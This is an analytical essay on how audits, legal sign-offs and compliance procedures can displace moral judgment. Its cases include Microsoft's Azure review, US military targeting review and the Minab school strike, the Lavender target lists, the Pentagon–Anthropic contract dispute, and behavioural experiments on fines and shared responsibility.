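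The old audits are more an example of faked review than of review displacing moral judgment. Few insiders believed the reports, and the regulator mostly just skimmed them. Better incentives led auditors to report readings more honestly, but the readings couldn't show whether the legal limit was strict enough, or whether a plant that met it should have stood next to a school.

A regulator could assign red teams to AI developers at random, pay the teams from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Judging a red team's accuracy would be harder than judging a pollution auditor's, though. Two honest engineers measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but a second red team may find a flaw because somebody on it had a better idea.

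### Audits that change the paperwork

Even an honest audit improves safety only if someone acts on it. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions arising from safety audits and found that most changed documents rather than working conditions. Hutchinson discussed the findings on The Safety of Work, a safety research podcast, whose notes describe the connection between audits and physical safety improvements as weak.

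Changing a document can make people safer. A written rule that workers must cut the power before cleaning a machine can prevent injuries if they follow it. But an auditor who checks only whether the rule exists can close the case without watching anyone clean the machine. The equivalent in AI would be a red team whose findings lead to a longer list of known limitations but no change to the model.

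*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) analyses what 44 reports on major accidents said about earlier audits. Investigators complained that auditors had concentrated more on paperwork than on operations, neglected critical hazards and let known problems get worse. Some audits were "failing silently", meaning that auditors missed a threat while praising the company's performance. Such an audit can give the same false reassurance as the Nimrod's safety case.

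Accident reports are a biased source for judging audits in general, because nobody investigates the accidents that audits prevented, and warning signs are much easier to recognise after an accident. The reports show how audits can fail but not how often. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked on The Safety of Work whether audits make work safer.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

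In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) responded to employees and members of the public who feared that the Israeli military was using the company's Azure cloud service and AI to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft had carried out an internal review and hired an unnamed outside firm to find further facts. After interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used these technologies to target or harm people in the conflict. It also found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

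Microsoft acknowledged some limits of the review. It could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud operations, which ran through other providers.

On 6 August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit's sources said the recordings had helped prepare air strikes. Microsoft replied that its terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August it announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

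On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit in the ministry. The new review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith explained the decision by saying that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The review was continuing, and Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel was unaffected.

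Smith added that the reviewers had not looked at the ministry's data, because Microsoft protects its customers' privacy. They relied on the company's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

The limits that Microsoft disclosed in May don't explain why the first review missed this, because the storage was on Azure, not on the ministry's own servers or with another provider. The later evidence came from Microsoft's own records, so the first reviewers might have found some of it if they had known what to look for. The Guardian reported that executives worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with them. If they were right, interviewing dozens of employees was a weaker test than it seemed.

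The May review established that a search of certain documents and interviews had turned up no breach. The September findings cast serious doubt on the conclusion that the ministry had kept to the terms. They did not establish that the military had used Azure to choose targets, so the statement about harm in Gaza could still be literally true.

But Microsoft had drawn a broader conclusion from the first review. Based on what it knew then, it believed it had abided by its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. Some of the employees who had raised concerns also wanted it to stop supplying the Israeli military altogether. Reviewing whether a customer has kept to its contract can't settle whether Microsoft should do that, because it may be wrong to supply a customer even if the customer has broken no rule.

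Even the contractual question was unclear. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services in a way that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in a way the law prohibits. Taken literally, the ban on harm would put any army that used the services to fight in breach. Microsoft did not explain how its reviewers had read the clause, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had looked for all harm or only unlawful harm.

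## Legal review of military targets

The distinction between harm and unlawful harm matters to an army because the law of war permits soldiers to kill, and sometimes to kill civilians. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of an American strike on an Iranian school, lists four principles that US forces must apply. An attack must be militarily necessary, and its target must be military. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality). The attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that the target is what they think it is.

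Proportionality is close to a moral judgment, since somebody has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage and no formula can do it. Legal review of a strike therefore involves more moral judgment than most reviews of an AI model. But it doesn't cover whether the war or its aims are justified, so a strike can satisfy all four principles in a war that should never have started.

### From a target to a strike

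American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, beginning with the commander's objectives and ending with an assessment of the damage. Most of the review of a single target happens in between:

| Step | Main question | What staff usually take as given |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Is this a lawful target, and would striking it help achieve the commander's aims? | Intelligence reports and database entries |
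| Collateral damage estimation | How many civilians would this weapon probably harm? | What the nearby buildings are and who uses them |
| Judge advocate's advice | Would the strike comply with the law and the commander's orders on the use of force? | The target's identity, the expected advantage and the estimate of harm |
| Commander's decision | Should the strike go ahead? | All of the above |

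During target development, analysts gather intelligence to show that a building, vehicle or person is a lawful target. Doctrine requires them to check the target's current status rather than rely only on an old database label.

Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, describes the later steps from experience as a US Navy judge advocate, a military lawyer who advises commanders. Specialists choose a weapon and a point of impact. They then predict civilian harm using collateral damage estimation, a step-by-step US military method that draws on intelligence, past strikes and computer models. A 2009 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out five levels of analysis. Staff first looked for civilian buildings within the weapon's reach, then considered whether a different weapon or angle of attack would spare them. They estimated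 a number of deaths only if a risk remained. According to Huntley, the method does not account for civilians who unexpectedly pass by or for secondary explosions, such as stored ammunition set off by a bomb.

In several wars, US forces also set a casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to send the decision to someone more senior. Suppose the cut-off is three, and staff expect an attack on a weapons store to kill four civilians. The local commander can't approve the attack, but a general might. If staff switch to a smaller bomb and the estimate falls to three, the local commander can approve the attack.

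The cut-off usefully gave staff a reason to look for a less deadly method. But it only determines who makes the decision, and doesn't show whether the strike is right. Three deaths might be far too many for a store containing a dozen rifles, while four might be defensible if the store held rockets that were about to be fired at a crowded city.

The expected number of deaths can also be the same for very different risks. A strike on a house that certainly contains four neighbours has an expected toll of four, and so does a strike on a house with a one-in-ten chance of containing 40 wedding guests. The cut-off also applies to each strike separately, so a hundred strikes with an estimate of three deaths each would be expected to kill 300 civilians without any strike having to go to a general.

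Requiring senior approval for a decision may not lead to any refusals. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, Michael Gordon of the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. Commanders may have proposed only the strongest cases, but outsiders have little reason to trust an extra approval step that never led to a refusal.

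The judge advocate mostly asks questions. Huntley would ask how recent the intelligence was, how reliable its source was, and what "specific and articulable facts" connected a person or building to the enemy. Judge advocates can also ask whether another weapon or a further precaution would reduce the harm. They have no veto, and the commander alone makes the final decision.

### Restraint and permission

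Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, interviewed more than 60 lawyers, commanders and other military staff for *The War Lawyers* (2020), his book about American and Israeli air strikes. *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, his article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, traces the lawyers' rise to the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which US troops killed more than 300 Vietnamese civilians. The US military responded with a program to teach the law of war.

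Many officers thought that legal limits had helped lose the war in Vietnam. Military lawyers answered that many of those limits had been political rather than legal, and began teaching commanders what the law allowed as well as what it forbade. They sometimes told commanders that the law allowed things the commanders had assumed were illegal.

According to Jones, militaries have since come to use law to produce strikes as well as to restrain them. In *Inside the Kill Chain*, Levin and Jones (2024) discuss law as a "force multiplier", including the legitimacy a military gains by having law on its side. When critics accused Israel of war crimes during its 2008–09 bombing of Gaza, Israel publicised the fact that lawyers had approved its planned strikes.

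Jones also found that commanders wanted more than advice from lawyers. They asked "can we go ahead?", as if the lawyer could grant permission. One lawyer felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders came for moral absolution. Another saw legal support as vital to getting people to kill on behalf of the state. Jones (2021), in *The lawyers who sign off who lives and dies in modern wars*, concludes that legal boundaries do not always help people tell right from wrong.

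Few people inside any review process have described displacement so directly. But most of these accounts come from lawyers describing their own importance, and a commander who asks "can we go ahead?" may already have thought hard about whether they should. It would help to know how often commanders call off strikes that their lawyers have cleared.

In a mostly admiring review for *Society and Space*, the political scientist Tracey Blasenheim objects that Jones says law both enables and constrains violence but shows it almost exclusively enabling. Blasenheim also complains that the book provides "virtually no examples" of law making killing seem legitimate. American and Israeli legal arguments have failed to persuade most of the world, so it isn't clear whom they do persuade. Jones hints that legal review may mainly soothe the consciences of those who pull the trigger. If so, lawyers could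 displace moral judgment within an army without convincing anyone outside it.

Military lawyers see their work differently. Huntley argues that a lawyer who asks why an analyst thinks a car is hostile is testing the case for killing its occupants, and that one who waits in an office for questions has failed at the job. Jones's own research describes a case in Afghanistan where a lawyer made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander attacked anyway, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. The legal advice in that case was also the better moral advice, and the problem was that the commander could ignore it.

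There seem to be no public figures on how many strikes American or Israeli commanders have cancelled or changed after legal advice, and such figures would be hard to interpret. Staff may never propose a strike they know a lawyer will reject, and a lawyer who suggests a smaller bomb at a planning meeting may leave no record of a refusal. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the advice works well or that it hardly matters.

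Huntley thinks the most useful reform would be to make reducing civilian harm an explicit objective for every commander, because legal advice is not enough and the objectives shape every later step. Some evidence suggests that this can work. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on Afghan homes more tightly than the law required. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted about half as many civilian deaths from air attacks in 2010 as in 2009, although other changes in the fighting may have contributed.

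### Minutes instead of weeks

Planned strikes, which the military calls deliberate, can go through weeks or months of review. Dynamic strikes, against targets that turn up during operations, get hours or minutes. Jones estimates that about 85 percent of targets in the American-led campaign against Islamic State after 2014 were dynamic.

At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad, each person who had to approve a strike held a table tennis paddle with one green side and one red side. The commander authorised the strike once every paddle showed green. This procedure ensured that everyone had agreed, but not that they had time to think. "Sometimes it took seconds," an official who worked there told Jones. Other lawyers described waking to a pager and having to advise at once on limited information.

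Strikes in self-defence get even less scrutiny, often going ahead without a formal collateral damage estimate, although the law still requires proportionality. Huntley relays a New York Times allegation that some special operations staff deliberately mislabelled attacks as self-defence to avoid the stricter process. If true, those staff were evading the review, which is different from the review displacing their judgment.

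Jones notes that Human Rights Watch has found that time-sensitive strikes tend to kill more civilians than planned ones. Haste is probably only part of the reason, because they also often take place in cities, against enemies without uniforms or bases, and sometimes while friendly troops are under fire. More time would improve the intelligence for a strike only if staff used it to gather more information.

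### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. A fence put up between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. Satellite images showed that the building's watchtowers were gone and that it had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

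A preliminary military investigation found the United States at fault for a strike on a school in Iran, according to *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied data that still labelled the school a military target, and officers at Central Command, which ran the war, used it to create the strike coordinates. An official gave a similar account in a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

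Later reports suggest that people had noticed the mistake years earlier. In July, Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter in which 25 senators summarised press accounts of the investigation. According to these accounts, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database.

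The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a claim by CNN's sources that the military's targeting software carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

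The number of dead is uncertain. Iranian officials initially reported at least 175 deaths, and state media later reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. In April, the Minab prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. By October, Airwars (2026), a research group that documents civilian deaths, had identified at least 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

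People also disagree about whether AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Analysts use the Maven Smart System, a military intelligence platform, to sort satellite and other data. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude works with it to flag points of interest. Officials told the newspaper that the error was human and probably did not come from new technology. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), the legal researcher Natali Gbele replies that human error is hard to separate from the systems that select what people see. An analyst may also trust a label more because a computer displayed it. Gbele therefore thinks the duty to verify a target should include checking the software.

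That seems right as a rule for the future, but as an explanation of Minab it goes beyond the published evidence. The evidence doesn't establish that Maven or Claude played any part in choosing the school, and an old label and a hurried commander would have been enough to make it a target.

The government has still not given a full account. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told lawmakers that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). A neighbouring base would not have made the school a lawful target. Cooper also said the investigation was nearly finished and agreed to publish an unclassified version, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026).

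The investigating officer had reportedly submitted findings in April. An official told Cohen that the delay came from having to examine failures that went back years. Cohen's sources also said that commanders had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike, though the official said the investigation was meant to replace it. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon intended to hold the findings until after November's elections.

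### Checking the file against the world

US doctrine places a judge advocate at each level of the targeting process. Nobody has published what the lawyers saw or advised before the Minab strike, but Just Security argues that a legal review based on the old label would not have revealed the mistake. The damage estimate would not have revealed it either if staff believed the building was an empty military facility, because they could have carried out every step correctly and still predicted almost no civilian deaths.

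Reading a target's database entry does not reveal whether the entry is out of date, however many people review it. Gbele cites reports that US and Israeli forces struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of 2,000 database entries were out of date. If five people approved each target by reading only its entry, all 20 mistaken targets would pass. Only four would remain if a single analyst compared each entry with a recent satellite image and caught 80 percent of the errors.

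A reviewer can still send a file back. Huntley's question about the age of the intelligence might have prevented the disaster at Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the software also flagged the age of the intelligence, and commanders overrode the warning. In that case, the disaster partly supports stricter procedure, because a rule that nobody could bypass would have forced someone to look at the building again.

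Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that US forces had improved their checks in recent years by drawing on several intelligence sources and on teams that advised about nearby civilians. ProPublica reported that the government had since cut about 90 percent of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm. Central Command's team of ten shrank to one before the military refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody has shown that a larger team would have caught the error, though its members would have had a reason to look for a school.

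The people in a targeted building have no advocate in the legal review. In their interview, Levin and Jones point out that the military talks of "prosecuting" a target, although the target gets no defence, judge or appeal.

### AI-generated target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, software helped to create target files. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that rated how likely residents were to be militants. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

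If those figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or police officer. The check involved a human but gave that person little chance of finding the most likely errors.

The officers also described limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a strike on a senior commander. In December 2024, the New York Times separately reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians.

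The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and that it did not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm was excessive.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require an independent examination and hurried officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The testimony of six anonymous officers cannot establish how common that was. Records of how long analysts spent on each recommendation, and how many they rejected, would be much better evidence.

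### The legal opinion on boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, US forces killed 11 people in an attack on a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs. Similar strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. Drug smuggling is a crime, and police may not normally kill suspects who pose no immediate threat. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would bring the strikes under the more permissive law of war.

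The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, supported the strikes in a classified opinion. American newspapers reported that the office relied heavily on the White House's account of the cartels as armed enemies. The office also concluded that participants could not be prosecuted, an assurance that recalls the department's 2002 memos on interrogation.

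The government argues that the drugs kill many Americans, that cartels use the profits to pay for violence, and that the strikes are lawful. Many specialists in the law of war reply that selling drugs, however deadly, is not an armed attack. NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at the military command responsible for the region had disagreed with the government's legal argument and been overruled. The Pentagon denied that lawyers who knew about the operations had raised concerns.

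Once staff accept that there is an armed conflict, they can carry out the rest of the review scrupulously. Analysts can confirm that a boat matches the intelligence and estimate zero collateral damage because everyone aboard counts as an enemy. As at Minab, the classification matters more than the later steps. A satellite image could have corrected the label on the school there, but the classification of the people on the boat rests on a contested legal argument that the public has not been able to read in full.

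### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed largely over whether legality should be the only test for using an AI model. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work but wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused. In late February, Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work.

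The Pentagon said it had no interest in unlawful surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. This position has a serious democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a government and legislators can change the law, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. People also disagree about morality, so a soldier bound by each supplier's ethical views might not know what the equipment will do in an emergency.

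Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each exception. His first reason was about safety: current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A practice can therefore be legal simply because legislators never imagined it would be possible.

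The boat strikes suggest that "any lawful use" may in practice mean any use that the government's own lawyers consider lawful, at least until a court or Congress intervenes. A supplier can't check a classified legal opinion. But a supplier that insists on its own interpretation of the law would be making national security decisions without the necessary intelligence or a public mandate.

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI revealed an agreement that allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. It said the agreement also protected limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff. But in the published wording, the limit on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control,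 so a change in those rules could weaken that limit. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language against intentional surveillance of Americans.

| | Pentagon | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for use | Legality | Legality, with two exceptions | Legality, with stated limits partly tied to existing law |
| Main protection against misuse | Law and military oversight | Contract terms | Contract terms, technical safeguards and company staff |
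| Main weakness | The law may lag behind, and the government interprets it first | An unelected company sets the limits | Some limits may change with the law |

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld it two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

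The security argument has some force, since a military that depends on a model needs to know that its supplier won't change it during an operation. But OpenAI also keeps control of its safeguards, so a supplier's ability to change its model can't alone explain why the government treated the two companies so differently. The judges also didn't have to decide whether the two exceptions were morally right, because a government may lawfully exclude a supplier even if its objections were sound.

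Neither company's limits would clearly have prevented the Minab strike. According to the officials, people chose and approved a target in a foreign country, so the strike involved neither domestic surveillance nor an autonomous weapon. A clause allowing only lawful use would have been no more effective if everyone who approved the strike believed the school was part of a naval base.

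## How compliance changes the judgment of the people inside

Reviewers can have all the right facts and still misjudge a release, because the procedure may change what they think they are deciding. A decision frame is the kind of decision a person thinks they are making, such as an ethical or a business decision. *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, by Weber, Kopelman and Messick, says that people ask themselves what someone like them does in a situation like this, sometimes without putting the question into words. A manager who thinks of a release as a risk to strangers might answer differently from one who thinks of it as the last item on a checklist.

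### Weak penalties and strong ones

Researchers have mostly studied this by looking at penalties. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999), people played managers of factories that gave off toxic gas. The companies in the industry had agreed to run scrubbers, which clean the smoke, most of the time. Running them cost money, so each manager could profit by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. Some managers risked no penalty for breaking it, while others faced a small chance of an inspection and a small fine.

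People cooperated less under a weak penalty than under none, and a second study found the same. The second study also suggested that this happened because the penalty led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

Tenbrunsel and Messick explain the result in two steps. People infer from the penalty what kind of decision they are making, and that view then determines what they take into account. Someone who sees an ethical choice asks whether to keep the agreement and mostly ignores the size of the fine, while someone who sees a business choice compares the fine with the savings. A third study supported the second step.

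Suppose a manager can save $50,000 by switching off the scrubbers. With a 5 percent chance of a $20,000 fine, the average fine is $1,000, so cheating pays. With a 50 percent chance of a $200,000 fine, the average is $100,000, which is more than the manager would save. A strong penalty can therefore restore cooperation, but only because cheating has become expensive, and the manager may still not think of it as wrong.

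Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues reported something similar in 2000 from rural Colombia, where villagers played a game about using a shared forest. Groups under a weakly enforced limit began to act more selfishly and did worse than groups that had no limit but could talk to each other.

Most penalties don't backfire, though. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined 187 results on how rewards and punishments affect cooperation. On average, punishments raised cooperation by about 0.7 standard deviations, a substantial effect. Tenbrunsel and Messick seem to have found an exception, where a penalty is strong enough to change how people frame a decision but too weak to deter anyone.

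### Fines at ten day-care centres

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, on top of the roughly 1,400 shekels parents already paid each month. The other four centres changed nothing.

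Over the next few weeks, late pick-ups at the six centres nearly doubled, with no similar rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but parents went on arriving just as late.

In *Modeling the Message* (2012), Killingsworth, a corporate compliance lawyer, thinks that once parents were fined for late pick-ups, they stopped seeing punctuality as a social obligation and saw lateness as something they could buy cheaply. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that depends less on morality. Before the fine, parents did not know what a centre might do if they were always late, and it might have refused to keep the child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small payment. The pick-up figures fit both explanations, but only the first involves a change in moral judgment.

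Ten centres in one city are a small sample, but evidence from Norwegian hospitals supports the same conclusion. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients stayed in hospital longer, on average, where hospital owners fined local councils for being slow to take them into care. In 2012, Norway introduced a national charge of 4,000 kroner a day, and delays fell sharply. Councils also received new money and duties at the time, so the higher charge may not fully explain the drop. Still, the contrast fits the idea that once people treat a penalty as a price, it has to be high enough to change their behaviour.

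### From a fine to a sign-off

A sign-off might have a similar effect. A company that asks its staff only whether a model is below a threshold suggests to them that releasing it is a matter of compliance rather than moral judgment. If the requirement is easy to meet, they may also infer that nobody senior is very worried, just as parents may have inferred from a small fine that being late wasn't serious.

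But a fine for lateness is only loosely comparable to a safety review. A parent who pays 10 shekels may feel that the money makes up for the teacher's trouble, while the people a model harms get nothing from its review. Parents who paid could also be sure of being allowed to come late, but a reviewer can refuse to approve a model. And a good review makes people look for harm, which a fine does not.

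The prospect of blame can also affect judgment. Sooy (2016), in *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, describes a dispute over whether American securities regulators should let companies accept a penalty without admitting or denying fault, as they often do. Opponents argue that this reduces the fine to a cost of business. A safety sign-off raises a slightly different worry, because it may reassure people before they act that nobody will find them at fault.

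A 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore more closely resembles a sign-off because it tested what people do after completing an ethical formality. Advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this conflict of interest. The advisers who disclosed it may have felt that honesty about their motives entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have expected listeners to discount their advice.

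Disclosure doesn't always have this effect. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, more of them avoided one if they would have to disclose it. A review could likewise make a team more careful while the product is still easy to change, and less careful once the product has passed.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe the same harmful product to several hundred managers, tell half of them that it had passed a safety review that did not cover the harm, and ask everyone what kind of decision this was and whether they would release the product. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI deployment reviews, so the argument that sign-offs change how people see the decision rests on analogy.

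### Four people and one release

Most releases need several approvals, so each person can rely on the others. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article.

Suppose a company wants to sell companion chatbots to lonely teenagers and requires four approvals:

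| Person | What they check | What they leave to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Does the chatbot break the content rules? | The safety reviewer will decide whether the results are good enough |
| Safety reviewer | Do the results meet the threshold? | The lawyer will object if teenagers shouldn't have the product |
| Lawyer | Is the sale legal? | The executive will decide whether it is right |
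| Executive | Have the other three approved? | The experts would have objected to anything seriously wrong |

All four can truthfully say they did their jobs. The executive believes three experts have found the product fit to sell, but none of them has considered whether anyone should sell artificial friends to lonely teenagers. The formal review has displaced moral judgment, and Meta's chatbot rules may have got past several departments in the same way.

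Thompson thought individuals could still be responsible in such cases, and he wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed, knew and could have done. He rejected placing all the blame on the person at the top or only on the organisation as a whole. On this view, the lawyer isn't to blame for missing a technical fault, but may be to blame for withholding doubts about the product because they weren't legal doubts.

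The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people come to feel less responsible than they are, as part of what he called moral disengagement. They may shift responsibility onto whoever authorised the act, or spread it across a group. Bandura called the first "displacement of responsibility", which is different from displacement of moral judgment. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, students chose stronger electric shocks for other people, none of which were actually delivered, when they believed the whole group's choices determined the punishment.

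Adding reviewers can still help a great deal if they work independently. Suppose each of the four, working alone, would have a 70 percent chance of spotting and raising a serious moral problem. The chance that all four miss it is 0.3 to the fourth power, or less than 1 percent. But if they rely on one another and each person's chance falls to 20 percent, the chance that at least one raises it is only 59 percent, compared with 70 percent for a single reviewer who takes full responsibility. In this example, the chain does worse than that single reviewer whenever each person's chance drops below about 26 percent.

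An experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) gives a rough idea of how much less likely people are to act when they think others could. Students heard someone on an intercom apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. If five people each had a 31 percent chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would help would be 84 percent, about the same as for one person who believed they were the only listener.

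Hospital nurses are a better comparison for reviewers than bystanders are, because checking is a reviewer's job and the reviewer's name is on the record. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children. When the hospital required a second nurse to check a dose, errors were no less common than when one nurse checked it alone. Only about 1 percent of the required double-checks were independent, because the second nurse usually already knew the first one's answer. Errors were less common when nurses did a second check that the hospital did not require. Nurses may take a check more seriously when they choose to do it, or those who chose to may have been more careful to begin with.

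The company selling the chatbot could make its review process safer without adding a fifth approval. It could have the four people write down their views before seeing one another's, and ask one of them to judge whether it is right to sell the product. That person could still answer badly, but could no longer assume that someone else was considering the question.

### Rules and values in ethics programs

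People who work under an approval chain also learn what their company cares about from the rest of the company. Many large American companies set up formal ethics programs after 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines offered lighter penalties to companies with effective ones. By 2018, 54 percent of employees worldwide reported that their organisations had internal systems to investigate and punish ethical violations, according to survey figures cited in Chui and Grieder's paper on such systems.

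In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School distinguished two kinds of program. A compliance-oriented program is meant to prevent lawbreaking through rules, monitoring and punishment, and lawyers usually run it. A values-oriented program, which Paine called an integrity strategy, is meant to get employees to use shared values in their own decisions, and managers throughout the company are responsible for it.

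One of Paine's examples was the retailer Sears. In 1992, customers and regulators in several states accused its car repair centres of selling unnecessary work. Paine doubted that anyone had set out to cheat customers. Managers had given staff sales quotas and commissions without making clear where preventive maintenance ended and unnecessary work began. A rule against fraud would not have helped an employee with a quota to meet decide whether to recommend replacing an old part that still worked.

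Killingsworth also worries that compliance programs consisting mainly of monitoring and punishment encourage employees to weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the chance of getting caught. Such programs treat all employees as if they already thought this way. The economist Gary Becker did so when he worked out that it made sense to park illegally for a short stop in New York, and he later developed a theory of crime from the same reasoning. Employees may also take such a program as a sign that managers don't trust them.

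In *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* (1999), Gary Weaver and Linda Treviño tested Paine's distinction by surveying employees of a large financial services company. Seeing the company's ethics program as values-oriented was linked to seven outcomes in employees' attitudes and behaviour, while seeing it as compliance-oriented was linked to four of the same outcomes. The values orientation also generally made the greater unique contribution to those outcomes.

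The link between either orientation and employees' willingness to report misconduct depended on how strongly employees perceived the other. It would make sense for the two to work together, because an employee who sees something wrong needs both a reason to care and a safe, clear way to report it.

For another study published the same year, Treviño, Weaver and two colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. Programs that employees saw as values-oriented had the best results, and a compliance orientation also helped. Results were worst where employees believed the program existed to protect top management from blame.

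If executives at an AI company ignore a deployment review's safety report while planning a release but quote it as soon as a journalist asks about a harmed user, employees could easily conclude that the report is there to defend the company. They may then put less effort into the next one, or keep a vague worry to themselves because they expect nobody to use it.

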